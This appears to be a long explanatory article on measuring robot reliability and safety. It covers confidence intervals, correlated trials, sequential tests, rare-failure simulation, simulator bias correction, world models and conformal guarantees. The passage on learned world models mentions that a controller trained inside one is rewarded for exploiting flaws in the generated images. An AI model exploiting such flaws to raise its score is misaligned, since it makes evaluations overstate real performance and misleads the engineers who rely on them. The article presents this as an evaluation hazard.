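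A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about the success rate before the trials. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k successes in n trials, the interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. The uniform prior has little influence, since after a clean record it counts as one extra successful trial. A prior equivalent to 1,000 successful trials would turn ten perfect trials into an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and nearly all of that assurance would come from the prior.

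Ten trials per task were still common in late 2026. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a VLA model on full-sized humanoid robots that loaded a washing machine, watered plants and carried boxes, and compared it with ACT, an older imitation-learning method. ACT completed one task in 3 of 10 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for its true success rate. It never succeeded on another task, but the upper limit of the interval was still 28%. Gu, Hou and colleagues warn that the intervals are not evidence of significant differences between methods.

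Gu and colleagues' main results are scores for partial progress, which average 68.3% for HAF-VLA and 53.3% for the next best model. Each trial is worth up to 15 points, in steps of 5. HAF-VLA's 66.7% for laundry is 100 points out of 150, which the robot could have earned by finishing the whole task in six of the ten trials or in none. The paper also reports full-task success rates, which distinguish between these cases.

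*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to estimate a single success rate, which narrows the interval to about ±10 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, gives the same number for trials on real robots. The review also criticises larger projects for omitting uncertainty, such as RoboArena, which ran thousands of trials across seven institutions but reported no confidence intervals.

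### Why 300 trials may be worth 81

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, and in robotics they rarely are. Suppose a robot tries to pick up 30 objects, 10 times each. If it drops a slippery bottle once, it will probably drop it again. Let ρ be the correlation between outcomes for the same object, and m the number of trials per object. For estimating the average success rate, n trials carry the information of

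n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3 this is 300/3.7, or about 81. If none of the 300 trials failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 3.6% instead of 1%.

More repetitions with the same objects add little information. With 30 objects, 100 attempts at each make 3,000 trials, but these are worth only about 98 independent ones, and no number of repetitions can raise that above 100. Trying 300 different objects once each would be worth 300 independent trials. A team with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more by adding objects than by repeating trials.

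Engineers also can't estimate the correlation ρ when every trial succeeds, because the data look the same whether ρ is 0 or 0.9. They have to take the value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one.

Besides objects, sources of dependence between trials include shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots. Dependence is especially strong in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks in which each job starts from whatever state the previous job left behind, so one misplaced part can spoil several later jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends either treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence between jobs. If the run is the unit, 20 runs of 15 jobs count as 20 observations, not 300.

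Whether repeated trials count as independent also depends on the claim. Fifty trials in one kitchen may be good evidence about that kitchen, but they are closer to a single observation for a claim about kitchens in general.

### Stopping early without cheating

Comparing two controllers takes more trials than measuring one, because both success rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* reports that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per controller, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false positive. A much larger difference would take far fewer trials to detect, but nobody knows the size of the difference beforehand.

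Many researchers would like to run a few trials, test for a difference, and continue if they find none. With an ordinary statistical test this is a mistake, since every extra look at the data is another opportunity for a false finding, like the second chance in the earlier example. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test called STEP that allows a look after every pair of trials. It works as follows:

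1. The team chooses a maximum number of trials per controller and a tolerated risk of a false finding, say 50 trials and 5%.
2. STEP spreads the risk evenly over the trials, which makes 0.1% available at each one. Unused risk carries over to later trials.
3. For every possible score, such as 4 successes against 9 after ten trials, it calculates the probability of reaching that score if the two controllers were equally good.
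4. It marks as many scores as possible as stopping points while keeping the total probability of reaching one by chance within the risk available so far.
5. The team runs the trials and stops at the first marked score. If it reaches the maximum without one, it draws no conclusion.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and two older sequential tests to results from real robots. One version of a towel-folding controller had succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and another in 92% of its 50, and the tests would have found the difference after 17 to 23 trials. Another controller cleaned up a spill 80% of the time with a familiar towel and mug, but 28% of the time with unfamiliar ones. The tests needed 7 to 14 trials to detect that drop.

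A third experiment shows how many trials it can take to confirm a smaller difference. Octo, a VLA model, put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials when other objects were present a fifth of the time, and in 59 of 100 when they were present two-fifths of the time. None of the statistical tests reached a conclusion. Snyder and colleagues estimate that, if these were the true rates, confirming the difference would require a budget of 500 trials. The inconclusive result does not show that clutter is harmless.

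STEP still requires independent trials. In the towel experiment, the robot started from five arrangements of the towel and tried each one ten times. The results support a comparison on those five arrangements, but are much weaker evidence about all the ways a towel can land on a table. STEP is also limited to outcomes that are either success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) removes this restriction. A controller can win the comparison and still be unfit for use. The better towel-folding controller, for example, failed in 8% of its trials.

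### Toyota's evaluation of large behaviour models

The Toyota Research Institute used sequential tests in an unusually careful evaluation, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a controller trained on demonstrations of many tasks, here about 1,700 hours. The study tested whether such a model, after further training on one task, does better than a network trained on that task alone. It included 1,800 trials on two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation, usually with 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, controller and test condition.

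In the real trials, the operator did not know which controller was active. For each starting arrangement, the operator tested every controller in random order, which kept changes in lighting from favouring one of them. The operator reproduced each arrangement by moving the objects until the live camera image matched a stored one. The team calculated Bayesian posterior distributions for the success rates with a uniform prior, and adjusted its tests for the number of controllers compared on each task but not for the number of tasks.

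With all tasks combined, the large models with further training did better than the single-task networks. In setting a breakfast table, one large model given only 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a network trained on all of them. Differences on individual tasks were much harder to establish. Even with 200 simulated trials each, the team could show an improvement on only 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions. It could show one on 10 after changing the lighting, textures and camera positions. The team sees a serious risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

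The absolute success rates are weak evidence of how reliable a product would be, because the team deliberately made the tasks difficult and aimed for success rates near 50%. The intervals also apply only to the particular networks tested. Training the same design again could produce a better or worse network, but the team did not measure that variation because doing so would have cost too much. After the trials, the team discovered that a coding error had mis-scaled some of the training data. Because of the cost, it repeated only a small part of the evaluation in simulation and did not repeat the real trials.

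Scoring mistakes also limit what trials can support. A second group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those it checked. That hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50% and 80%. But a claim of at most one failure in a thousand needs 2,995 trials, and the same rate of disagreement would affect about 69 of them. A single overlooked failure would invalidate the claim.

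### A successful run can be dangerous

A success rate does not measure safety. Most evaluations record a success when a robot delivers a plate but knocks over a glass on the way, and a failure when it stops halfway and waits, even though it may have harmed nothing. In one of Toyota's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLA models, records both whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for two imaginary robots with 300 trials each.

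| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 270 | 240 |
| Unsafe success | 12 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 18 | 60 |
| Unsafe failure | 0 | 0 |

Robot A has a higher success rate than Robot B, 94% compared with 80%, but A did something unsafe in 4% of its trials. B did nothing unsafe, and if its trials were independent, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe trials is 1%. The formula for trials without a failure works for any event, and a safety claim should apply it to dangerous events.

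The benchmark also offers a combined score, which adds up the safe successes and reduces the credit for each according to the safety costs the robot incurred. Every other outcome scores zero, so a robot that stops harmlessly gets the same score as one that fails and hits someone. The developers use this score only as a secondary summary, and safety claims should probably not rely on it.

There is still little evidence from real robots. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) runs mainly in simulation, but it also tests two groups of tasks on a small physical arm and judges safety from video. Of 26 successful physical trials, 4 (15%) were unsafe, with an exact interval of 4% to 35%. In the simulated tasks, safety varied between models even though success rates were close to 100%. The paper notes that the usual definition of success often ignores how hard the robot presses, whether it moves other objects and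 whether it tilts what it is carrying. Where every model succeeded only through unsafe contact, the paper suggests that the task specification may be at fault.

Other studies have also found that runs counted as successes can be unsafe or poorly executed. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), Valle, Lu and colleagues had experts grade 908 runs that an automatic check had counted as successes. Some included collisions, repeated drops or unstable movements, and a few seemed to have succeeded by luck. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) measures collisions separately from success for robots that follow written directions through a building. Early benchmarks in that field did not treat collisions as part of the task because they did not require the robot to steer around obstacles.

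When Gu and colleagues tested versions of their humanoid's controller with parts disabled, two versions moved the robot dangerously. They stopped those tests and reported "Unsafe" instead of a score. They were right to stop, but the label does not show how many trials were unsafe or how serious the movements were. An engineer collecting evidence for a safety claim should count each trial stopped by an intervention as unsafe, unless she can show that nothing unsafe would have happened without it.

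She also has to decide before the trials which events count as unsafe and arrange to detect them, for example with force sensors or a second observer. A person watching for the plate to arrive can easily miss the robot's elbow brushing against someone. Three hundred successful deliveries put a 1% bound on the rate of failed deliveries, but they can bound the collision rate only if someone was checking for collisions.

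## Simulation, rare failures and the gap to reality

A simulator can run thousands of trials at once without breaking anything or hurting anyone, so engineers use it to study failures that are too rare or too dangerous for physical trials. Finding out how a robot can fail requires different methods from estimating how often it will. A program that searches for collisions may find one within minutes, but it is designed to test unlikely conditions, so the share of its runs that end in a collision is not the robot's failure rate.

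### Searching for failures

Engineers call the search for individual failures falsification. One widely used version, adaptive stress testing, trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. For a delivery robot in a corridor, it works like this:

1. At each time step the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in the robot's range sensor.
2. The simulator moves everything forward and reports whether a collision has happened.
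3. The adversary earns a reward for causing a collision and loses some of it for every improbable disturbance.
4. Over many runs it learns to produce the most likely collision it can find.

Without the penalty in step 3, the adversary might produce a pedestrian who sprints across the corridor and dives under the wheels, a case from which engineers would learn very little. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how researchers used the method to look for the most likely ways that aircraft with a prototype collision avoidance system could still collide.

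Other searches map where failures begin. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes one for a car. Six conditions at ten levels each make a million combinations, which is too many to test, so the search concentrates on the extreme ones. When the controller passes at one combination and fails at a neighbouring one, the search narrows down the point between them at which the controller stops working. It can miss failures that occur only in the middle of the range.

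Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024). *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) points out that showing that some failure exists is also trivial in a setting such as city traffic. Whether to deploy the robot then depends on how often it fails.

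### A hundred million runs

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary operation and count. If the true rate is p, then N runs produce about pN failures, and that count typically varies by its square root. The relative error of the estimate is therefore roughly

1/√(pN)

Estimating a failure rate with a typical error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. At one failure in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs, and being within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384 million. If each run needs ten seconds of computing, 100 million runs would occupy one processor for 32 years, or a thousand processors for 12 days. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) already classes events as rare at about one in a thousand. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

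### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ w(x) × fail(x),  with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where the sum runs over the N simulated runs and fail(x) is 1 if the run with conditions x failed and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) compares the probability p(x) of those conditions in real operation with their probability q(x) in the simulation.

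Suppose there is oil on the floor in one delivery out of 10,000, and the robot overruns its stopping distance in 1% of those deliveries and in no others. The true failure rate is one in a million. Engineers simulate 20,000 deliveries and put oil on the floor in half of them. About 100 of the 10,000 oily runs fail. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of oil divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million. The error is about 10%, the same as with 100 million runs that simulate oil at its real frequency.

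The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of one in 10,000 for oily floors. If oily floors are ten times as common, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation cannot reveal the mistake.

The method also works badly when engineers don't know where the failures are. Suppose low sunlight blinds the camera and causes a failure in one in 100,000 deliveries on dry floors. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. The 10,000 dry runs have a 90% chance of containing no such failure, in which case the estimate stays at about one in a million. If one turns up, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is right on average, but in any single study it is far too low or far too high.

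Delecki and colleagues try to avoid this by learning which disturbances to make more common and adapting them to the system's current state. They tested the method on a balancing pendulum, a car approaching a crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system and an F-16's ground-avoidance system, with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per estimate, plain sampling had an average error of 28% to 81%, compared with 6% to 18% for their method. The controllers were mostly sets of rules, not neural networks.

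An older technique, the cross-entropy method, found only one of the two ways the pendulum can fall, left or right. Its estimates were about 54% too low and barely varied between repetitions, so repeating the study would not have revealed the error.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation does not require engineers to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. It approaches a rare failure through a series of near misses, each less rare given the one before. If F₁ contains all the runs that come fairly close to failure, F₂ those that come closer, and so on up to the failures themselves, then

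P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × …

Six factors of 10% multiply to one in a million. The procedure, adapted here from *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), has five steps:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary simulations and record how close the robot came to a person in each.
2. Take the 100 closest. If they all came within 1.2 m, then 1.2 m is the first threshold, and the probability of crossing it is about 10%.
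3. Make small random changes to the conditions of those 100 runs and simulate again. Accept a change only if the robot still comes within 1.2 m, and by a rule that keeps likely conditions likely. Continue until there are 1,000 runs again.
4. Take the 100 closest of these to set the next threshold, say 0.9 m.
5. Repeat until at least 100 of the runs are collisions, then multiply the fractions.

For a one-in-a-million failure this takes about 5,500 runs, because each round after the first needs only 900 new runs. The error is at least 23%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 30,000 runs if the runs were independent, but it takes more in practice because the altered runs resemble the ones they came from. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few runs in each round can make the estimate badly inaccurate.

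The method also works only for failures that follow near misses. If a control program crashes halfway through a normal delivery, the distance to the nearest person gives no warning, so thresholds on that distance would not guide the simulations towards the failure.

### A walking robot with a learned controller

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling on a neural network that controls Go2, a four-legged robot. As the simulated robot walked, the simulator put bumps and hollows of up to 10 cm in its path, chosen from a list of 10,000. A second network, trained on earlier runs, scored how risky each one was at that moment, and the simulator chose the riskier ones more often. A run failed if the robot fell, hit something hard with its body or thighs, got stuck or ran out of time.

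From 119,990 importance-sampled runs, He and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000, or about one in 2,800. The runs contained at least 681 failures, compared with about 43 expected from plain sampling, though these failures have different weights in the estimate.

The researchers then trained a specialist controller on risky situations and added a switch that chose between it and the original. The failure rate fell by 59%, to 1.47 in 10,000. The new system succeeded in 681 runs where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded.

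The same risk network guided the training, operated the switch and chose the test bumps, so an error in it could affect all three. To limit this, the simulator drew at least 1% of the bumps uniformly from the whole list. A bump that the network wrongly rated harmless would still appear at least a hundredth as often as under uniform sampling, and choosing it would multiply the weight of a resulting fall by up to 100. The estimate also assumes that all 10,000 bumps are equally common, which is not true of any real path.

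He and colleagues also tried importance sampling on a real arm that puts a banana on a plate. From 50 trials they estimated that their changes had cut the failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7%, but the trials' weights were so unequal that the effective sample size was only about 12.

### Several disturbances at once

The test of the walking robot varied only the ground. Outside a laboratory, the light may change while the camera is slightly out of place and someone phrases an instruction in an unfamiliar way. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) investigated whether success under single disturbances predicts success under several at once.

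Six VLA models attempted 40 simulated tasks, each with ten starting arrangements. Each model attempted every arrangement under each of six disturbances alone, and then under all six together at the same strength. The disturbances affected camera position, lighting, the robot's starting pose, image quality, motor accuracy and the wording of the instruction.

Success rates under single disturbances do not determine the success rate when they are combined. If a model succeeds 95% of the time under each of six disturbances, multiplying the rates predicts 74% success under all six together. But if the same 5% of arrangements cause all the failures, the model succeeds on the other 95% under all six disturbances applied one at a time. Measuring this share requires testing the same arrangements under each disturbance, and even then it is little evidence of how the model performs when the disturbances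 act together.

The counts below follow from the rates Sawada and Kasahara report for VLA-JEPA under mild disturbances. It was the model with the highest success rate in undisturbed tests.

| 400 arrangements | Succeeded with all six at once | Failed with all six at once |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded under every single disturbance | 313 | 39 |
| Failed under at least one | 35 | 13 |

Passing all six single tests was useful evidence, because arrangements that passed them all failed the combined test less often than the others did (11% versus 27%). But the arrangements that passed all six still accounted for 39 of the 52 failures on the combined test (75%).

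Averages can hide these changes. With OpenVLA-OFT under moderate disturbances, 13.5% of arrangements passed every single-disturbance test but failed the combined one, while 13.75% failed at least one single-disturbance test but passed the combined one. The overall pass rate moved by only 0.25 percentage points, although 27.25% of outcomes changed. The largest share of changed outcomes was 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA.

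Some of this may be luck, because VLA-JEPA and two of the other models choose their actions partly at random. A model that succeeded at random 95% of the time in every test would change outcome on about 29% of arrangements, mostly because it would have six chances to fail a single test and only one to fail the combined test. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for these three models and found similar rates, but luck alone would also produce that result. Luck is a harder explanation to support for OpenVLA-OFT, which is not one of the three models that act partly at random.

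Engineers therefore have to test combinations directly. Applying all six disturbances together tests only one combination, so the study can't show which pair or trio caused a particular failure. It also took place entirely in simulation.

### Errors in the simulator

A simulator needs verification, which checks how well it solves its equations, and validation, which checks how well those equations fit the world, as the National Research Council defines the terms. Rare failures make both harder, because a small error in the simulator can have a large effect on these failures.

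Many physics engines update a robot's speed first and then move it at the new speed, a scheme that Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, write as

next position = position + next speed × time step

The simpler scheme in the earlier braking example made the robot stop about 4 cm too late. With the same time step, this scheme makes it stop almost 4 cm too soon. When braking varied from stop to stop, the true overrun rate was 1.5%, but a simulator using this scheme would give only 0.19%. Running it a hundred million times would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. An engineer can catch the error by shortening the time step until the failure rate stops changing.

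Grasping is harder to simulate than braking because the physics engine must compute the forces at every contact point and whether each point slips. With many contacts, it may use an approximate solver, so engineers should check that the failure rate does not depend on when the solver stops.

For validation, engineers can measure many of the simulator's inputs directly. Johansson and colleagues address those that remain uncertain. In their simulation, a network trained by imitation passes a box from one robot arm to another, and the box's weight and friction are not known exactly. They simulate the whole task once with their best guess and find the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. They then recalculate only those moments for 2,304 combinations of weight and friction. If the risk is too high, the robot can first probe the box to narrow the range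 of possible values. The method assumes that everything else in the simulator is accurate. Each recalculation also starts from the position reached with the best-guess box, although the robot might have moved differently with a heavier one.

Engineers measure the remaining gap by recreating real trials in the simulator, with the same controller and the same objects in the same places. The average difference between real and simulated results is the simulator's bias. Engineers also need to know how often the two results agree on individual trials, because a simulator can match the real success rate while failing on different trials from the real robot.

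### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such paired trials to correct a simulator's bias. Their method, SureSim, estimates real performance as

mean simulated result over many runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a controller succeeds in 90% of many simulated runs. In the paired trials, it succeeds 80% of the time on the real robot and 92% in simulation. The correction is 80 − 92 = −12 points, so the estimated real success rate is 90 − 12 = 78%. This is slightly below the 80% measured on the real robot because, judging by the simulated results, the paired trials were a little easier than average.

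The correction removes the bias however bad the simulator is, but the simulations make the estimate more precise only if simulated and real results agree closely enough on individual trials. The table shows two ways 100 paired trials could produce the figures above.

| Outcome | Good agreement | Poor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 80 | 72 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeds | 12 | 20 |
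| Only the real robot succeeds | 0 | 8 |
| Both fail | 8 | 0 |
| Estimate | 78% | 78% |
| Standard error | 3.3 points | 5.2 points |

The 100 real trials alone would have a standard error of 4.0 points. The simulations reduce this error in the first case and increase it in the second, where the correction varies more from trial to trial than the real results. In general, simulations help only if the variance of (real − simulated) is smaller than the variance of the real results. When real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between them must be above 0.5.

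Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them down in a set place. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp, and used 90% confidence intervals.

| Controller | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of (real − simulated) | Real trials saved |
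|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, a VLA model, from four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the average interval width for the diffusion policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would have helped little, because the 60 real trials limit the precision of the correction.

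These savings came after considerable effort to make the real and simulated results agree. Both controllers used the same random seed, and the simulated result was averaged over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one.

The guarantee also requires the extra simulations to represent the same range of situations as the real trials. No large library of objects exists in both physical and digital form, so the extra objects came from a separate digital collection. For π0 from four positions, the real scores averaged 82.5%, but the published averages give a corrected estimate of about 78%, because the extra objects were harder in simulation. Whether the corrected estimate is more accurate depends on which objects the robot will encounter.

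The last row of the table casts doubt on safety claims based on simulation. Without the hardest position, π0 scored 98% on the real robot, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. If a robot fails once in a thousand trials, 60 paired trials have a 94% chance of containing no real failure. *Beyond Binary Success* applies the same estimator to scenes reconstructed from images of real ones, which may improve the agreement between simulated and real results but does not make real failures more frequent in the paired trials.

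### Learned world models as simulators

Building a physics simulation of a new kitchen takes a lot of work. A learned world model avoids much of it. This neural network takes a camera image and a robot's action and generates the images that should follow. A person or another model then judges whether the robot in those images succeeded. In 2026 many groups proposed testing robots with world models, and they usually validated the models by comparing success rates across several controllers.

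The most relevant comparisons use real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced the RoboArena benchmark for eight controllers in 100 hours of computing on graphics processors, and its ranking closely matched the real one. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between real and predicted success rates for six controllers, each tested in 90 matched sessions. The world model in that test received each controller's actions in advance, so the controllers never had to react to generated images. *RoboWorld* is a harder test because its controllers did have to react to generated images, and errors in those images can lead to wrong actions and then to further errors.

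Other studies compare the world model with a physics simulator, so they do not measure the simulator's own gap to reality. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations for six world models, from 0.483 to 0.986, each based on five controllers. With only five, a correlation of 0.978 has a 95% interval from about 0.70 to almost 1, so these results are weak evidence for how the best models rank.

A world model's ratings can also have large errors despite a high correlation. A model that rated every controller 20 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. In *PrimeSim* (2026), an older world model had a correlation of 0.91 with the physics simulator but rated the three best controllers 12 to 18 points too low. PrimeSim's own world model was wrong by 2.8 points on average and never by more than 7.

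Overestimating a robot's success is more dangerous than underestimating it. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier world models tended to show a successful grasp where the robot had actually failed, and that its training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that robots did better in the generated world than in the real one. The latter study had only five real runs per task and controller.

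A world model validated on one set of controllers may not be accurate for another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar controllers may give wrong results for one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images. Training a controller inside the world model rewards it for exploiting such flaws whenever they raise its score.

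World models are already useful for choosing which of several controllers to try on a real robot, but their errors are still far too large for estimating rare failures. A typical error of 2.8 percentage points is about three times the difference between failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

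## Probabilistic guarantees built from sampled runs

A proof that a robot stops before a line may depend on its distance sensor never being wrong by more than 10 cm. When the distance comes from a camera and a large neural network, nobody can derive such a limit from the design. Engineers can instead measure the errors in sample runs and calculate a limit that holds in a new run with a stated probability, such as 95%. The proof's conclusion then holds with at least that probability.

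### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a simple way to calculate the limit:

1. After training the network, engineers make n calibration runs, which they keep out of the training data.
2. They give each run a score, such as the largest error during the run.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the tolerated chance of a miss, and the brackets mean rounding up.

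With probability at least 1 − α, the next run's score is at or below a threshold taken from the scores of the sampled runs. With 99 sampled runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If the new run is the same kind of run as the 99 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, in which case it cannot exceed the 95th-lowest calibration score.

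"The same kind of run" here means that the runs are exchangeable, that is, every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable. Visits to 100 hospital wards in random order are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because no ward comes up twice. If the engineers calibrate with new tyres and the tyres then wear down, later runs are not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

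Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution, which is one reason *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for robots. A VLA model with 7 billion parameters needs no more calibration runs than a controller with two neurons.

A small α requires many runs. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is greater than n, the list contains no score high enough, and the method gives no limit. For example, α = 0.001 requires at least 999 runs.

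### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs, but a company usually has only one calibration set. If its 99 runs happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low, and more than 5% of later runs will exceed it.

A threshold's coverage is the share of new runs that score below it. If the threshold is the 95th lowest score from 99 calibration runs, coverage follows a beta distribution, Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About one calibration set in 40 gives coverage below 90%. An engineer can reduce this risk by choosing a higher score as the threshold. The 98th lowest score has a 96% chance of giving at least 95% coverage.

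An unlucky sample of runs matters more when α is small. With 999 runs and α = 0.001, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 37% chance that new runs will exceed it at a rate above one in a thousand. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 runs. The same calculation gives the number of failure-free physical trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

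The guarantee is also an average over operating conditions. If 5% of runs take place at dusk and the camera fails in every one of them, coverage can still be 95%. Lindemann and colleagues point out that a separate guarantee for every input is impossible without further assumptions. Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing each error by its predicted usual size under those conditions. This makes the limit wider at dusk than at noon, but the 95% still refers to all conditions together.

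### From an error limit to a proof

Suppose the delivery robot that must stop before a painted line now estimates its distance with a camera network. Engineers drive the robot to the line 99 times, measure the true distance throughout, and record the network's largest overestimate in each run. The 95th smallest of these is 8 cm, so they make the controller subtract 8 cm from every estimate. The proof for the corrected controller holds whenever the overestimate stays within 8 cm, so the robot should stop in time in at least 95% of new runs.

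The score must be the largest error in the run, because the proof fails if the error exceeds the limit at any moment. Engineers also cannot treat 2,000 images from one run as 2,000 independent calibration points, because neighbouring images are nearly identical.

Subtracting 8 cm changes how the robot drives and therefore what its camera records, so the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. The engineers should repeat the calibration with the corrected controller and check that 8 cm is still enough.

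Lindemann and colleagues give a simulated example in which a robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places that it knows only from noisy sensors. If C is the conformal limit on the sensor error, the robot plans a path within 0.6 − C of each measured place. It then passes within 0.6 of the true place whenever the error stays below C. They repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three sample sizes. The limit held in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, close to the target of 95%.

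### Neural reachable tubes and the scenario approach

Sampled runs can also test a safety analysis done by a neural network. One traditional form of reachability analysis covers the possible states with a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five variables. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) studied three simulated cars that steer to avoid each other. This system has nine variables because each car has two coordinates and a heading.

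A network estimates the backward reachable tube, which is the set of starting states from which a collision within a set time is unavoidable. All other states should be safe, but the network makes mistakes. Lin and Bansal measure them as follows:

1. Choose a candidate safe set, made up of states that the network rates as safe by some margin.
2. Draw N starting states at random from this set.
3. Simulate the learned controller from each one and count the collisions, k.
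4. Find the smallest ε for which C(N, 0)(1 − ε)ᴺ + C(N, 1)ε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ + … + C(N, k)εᵏ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≤ δ.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, and δ is the tolerated chance that the sample is misleading. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the candidate set is unsafe.

In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated starts ended in a collision, about one in 5,000. With δ set at 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives an upper bound of about one in 3,800 on the unsafe share. An earlier method by the same researchers accepted only sets in which no sample collided. Tolerating some collisions lowered the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but made the safe set about 45% larger.

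Lin and Bansal derive this bound in two ways. The first uses conformal prediction, with a score for how close the cars came to colliding. The second uses the scenario approach, in which engineers use optimisation to choose a design that works in every sampled scenario except k that they may discard. A theorem then gives an upper bound on the probability that the design fails in a new scenario.

For these tubes, the two methods give the same bound, which is also the exact binomial bound for k failures in N physical trials. All three are the same calculation on the same set of runs, so citing all three provides no more evidence than citing one.

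Lin and Bansal also describe the two methods as equivalent in general, but their general proof shows only that any split conformal problem can be written as a scenario problem, not the reverse. That scenario problem is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as all the scores except the k highest, and its solution is the conformal threshold. A scenario problem can also choose several quantities at once, such as all the settings of a controller, and Lindemann and colleagues note that its bound depends on how many quantities it chooses.

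The unsafe share ε refers to states drawn at random from the safe set and doesn't account for how much time cars spend in each state. If traffic often passes through the unsafe states, collisions will be more frequent than expected from ε. The simulated cars also follow their equations of motion exactly.

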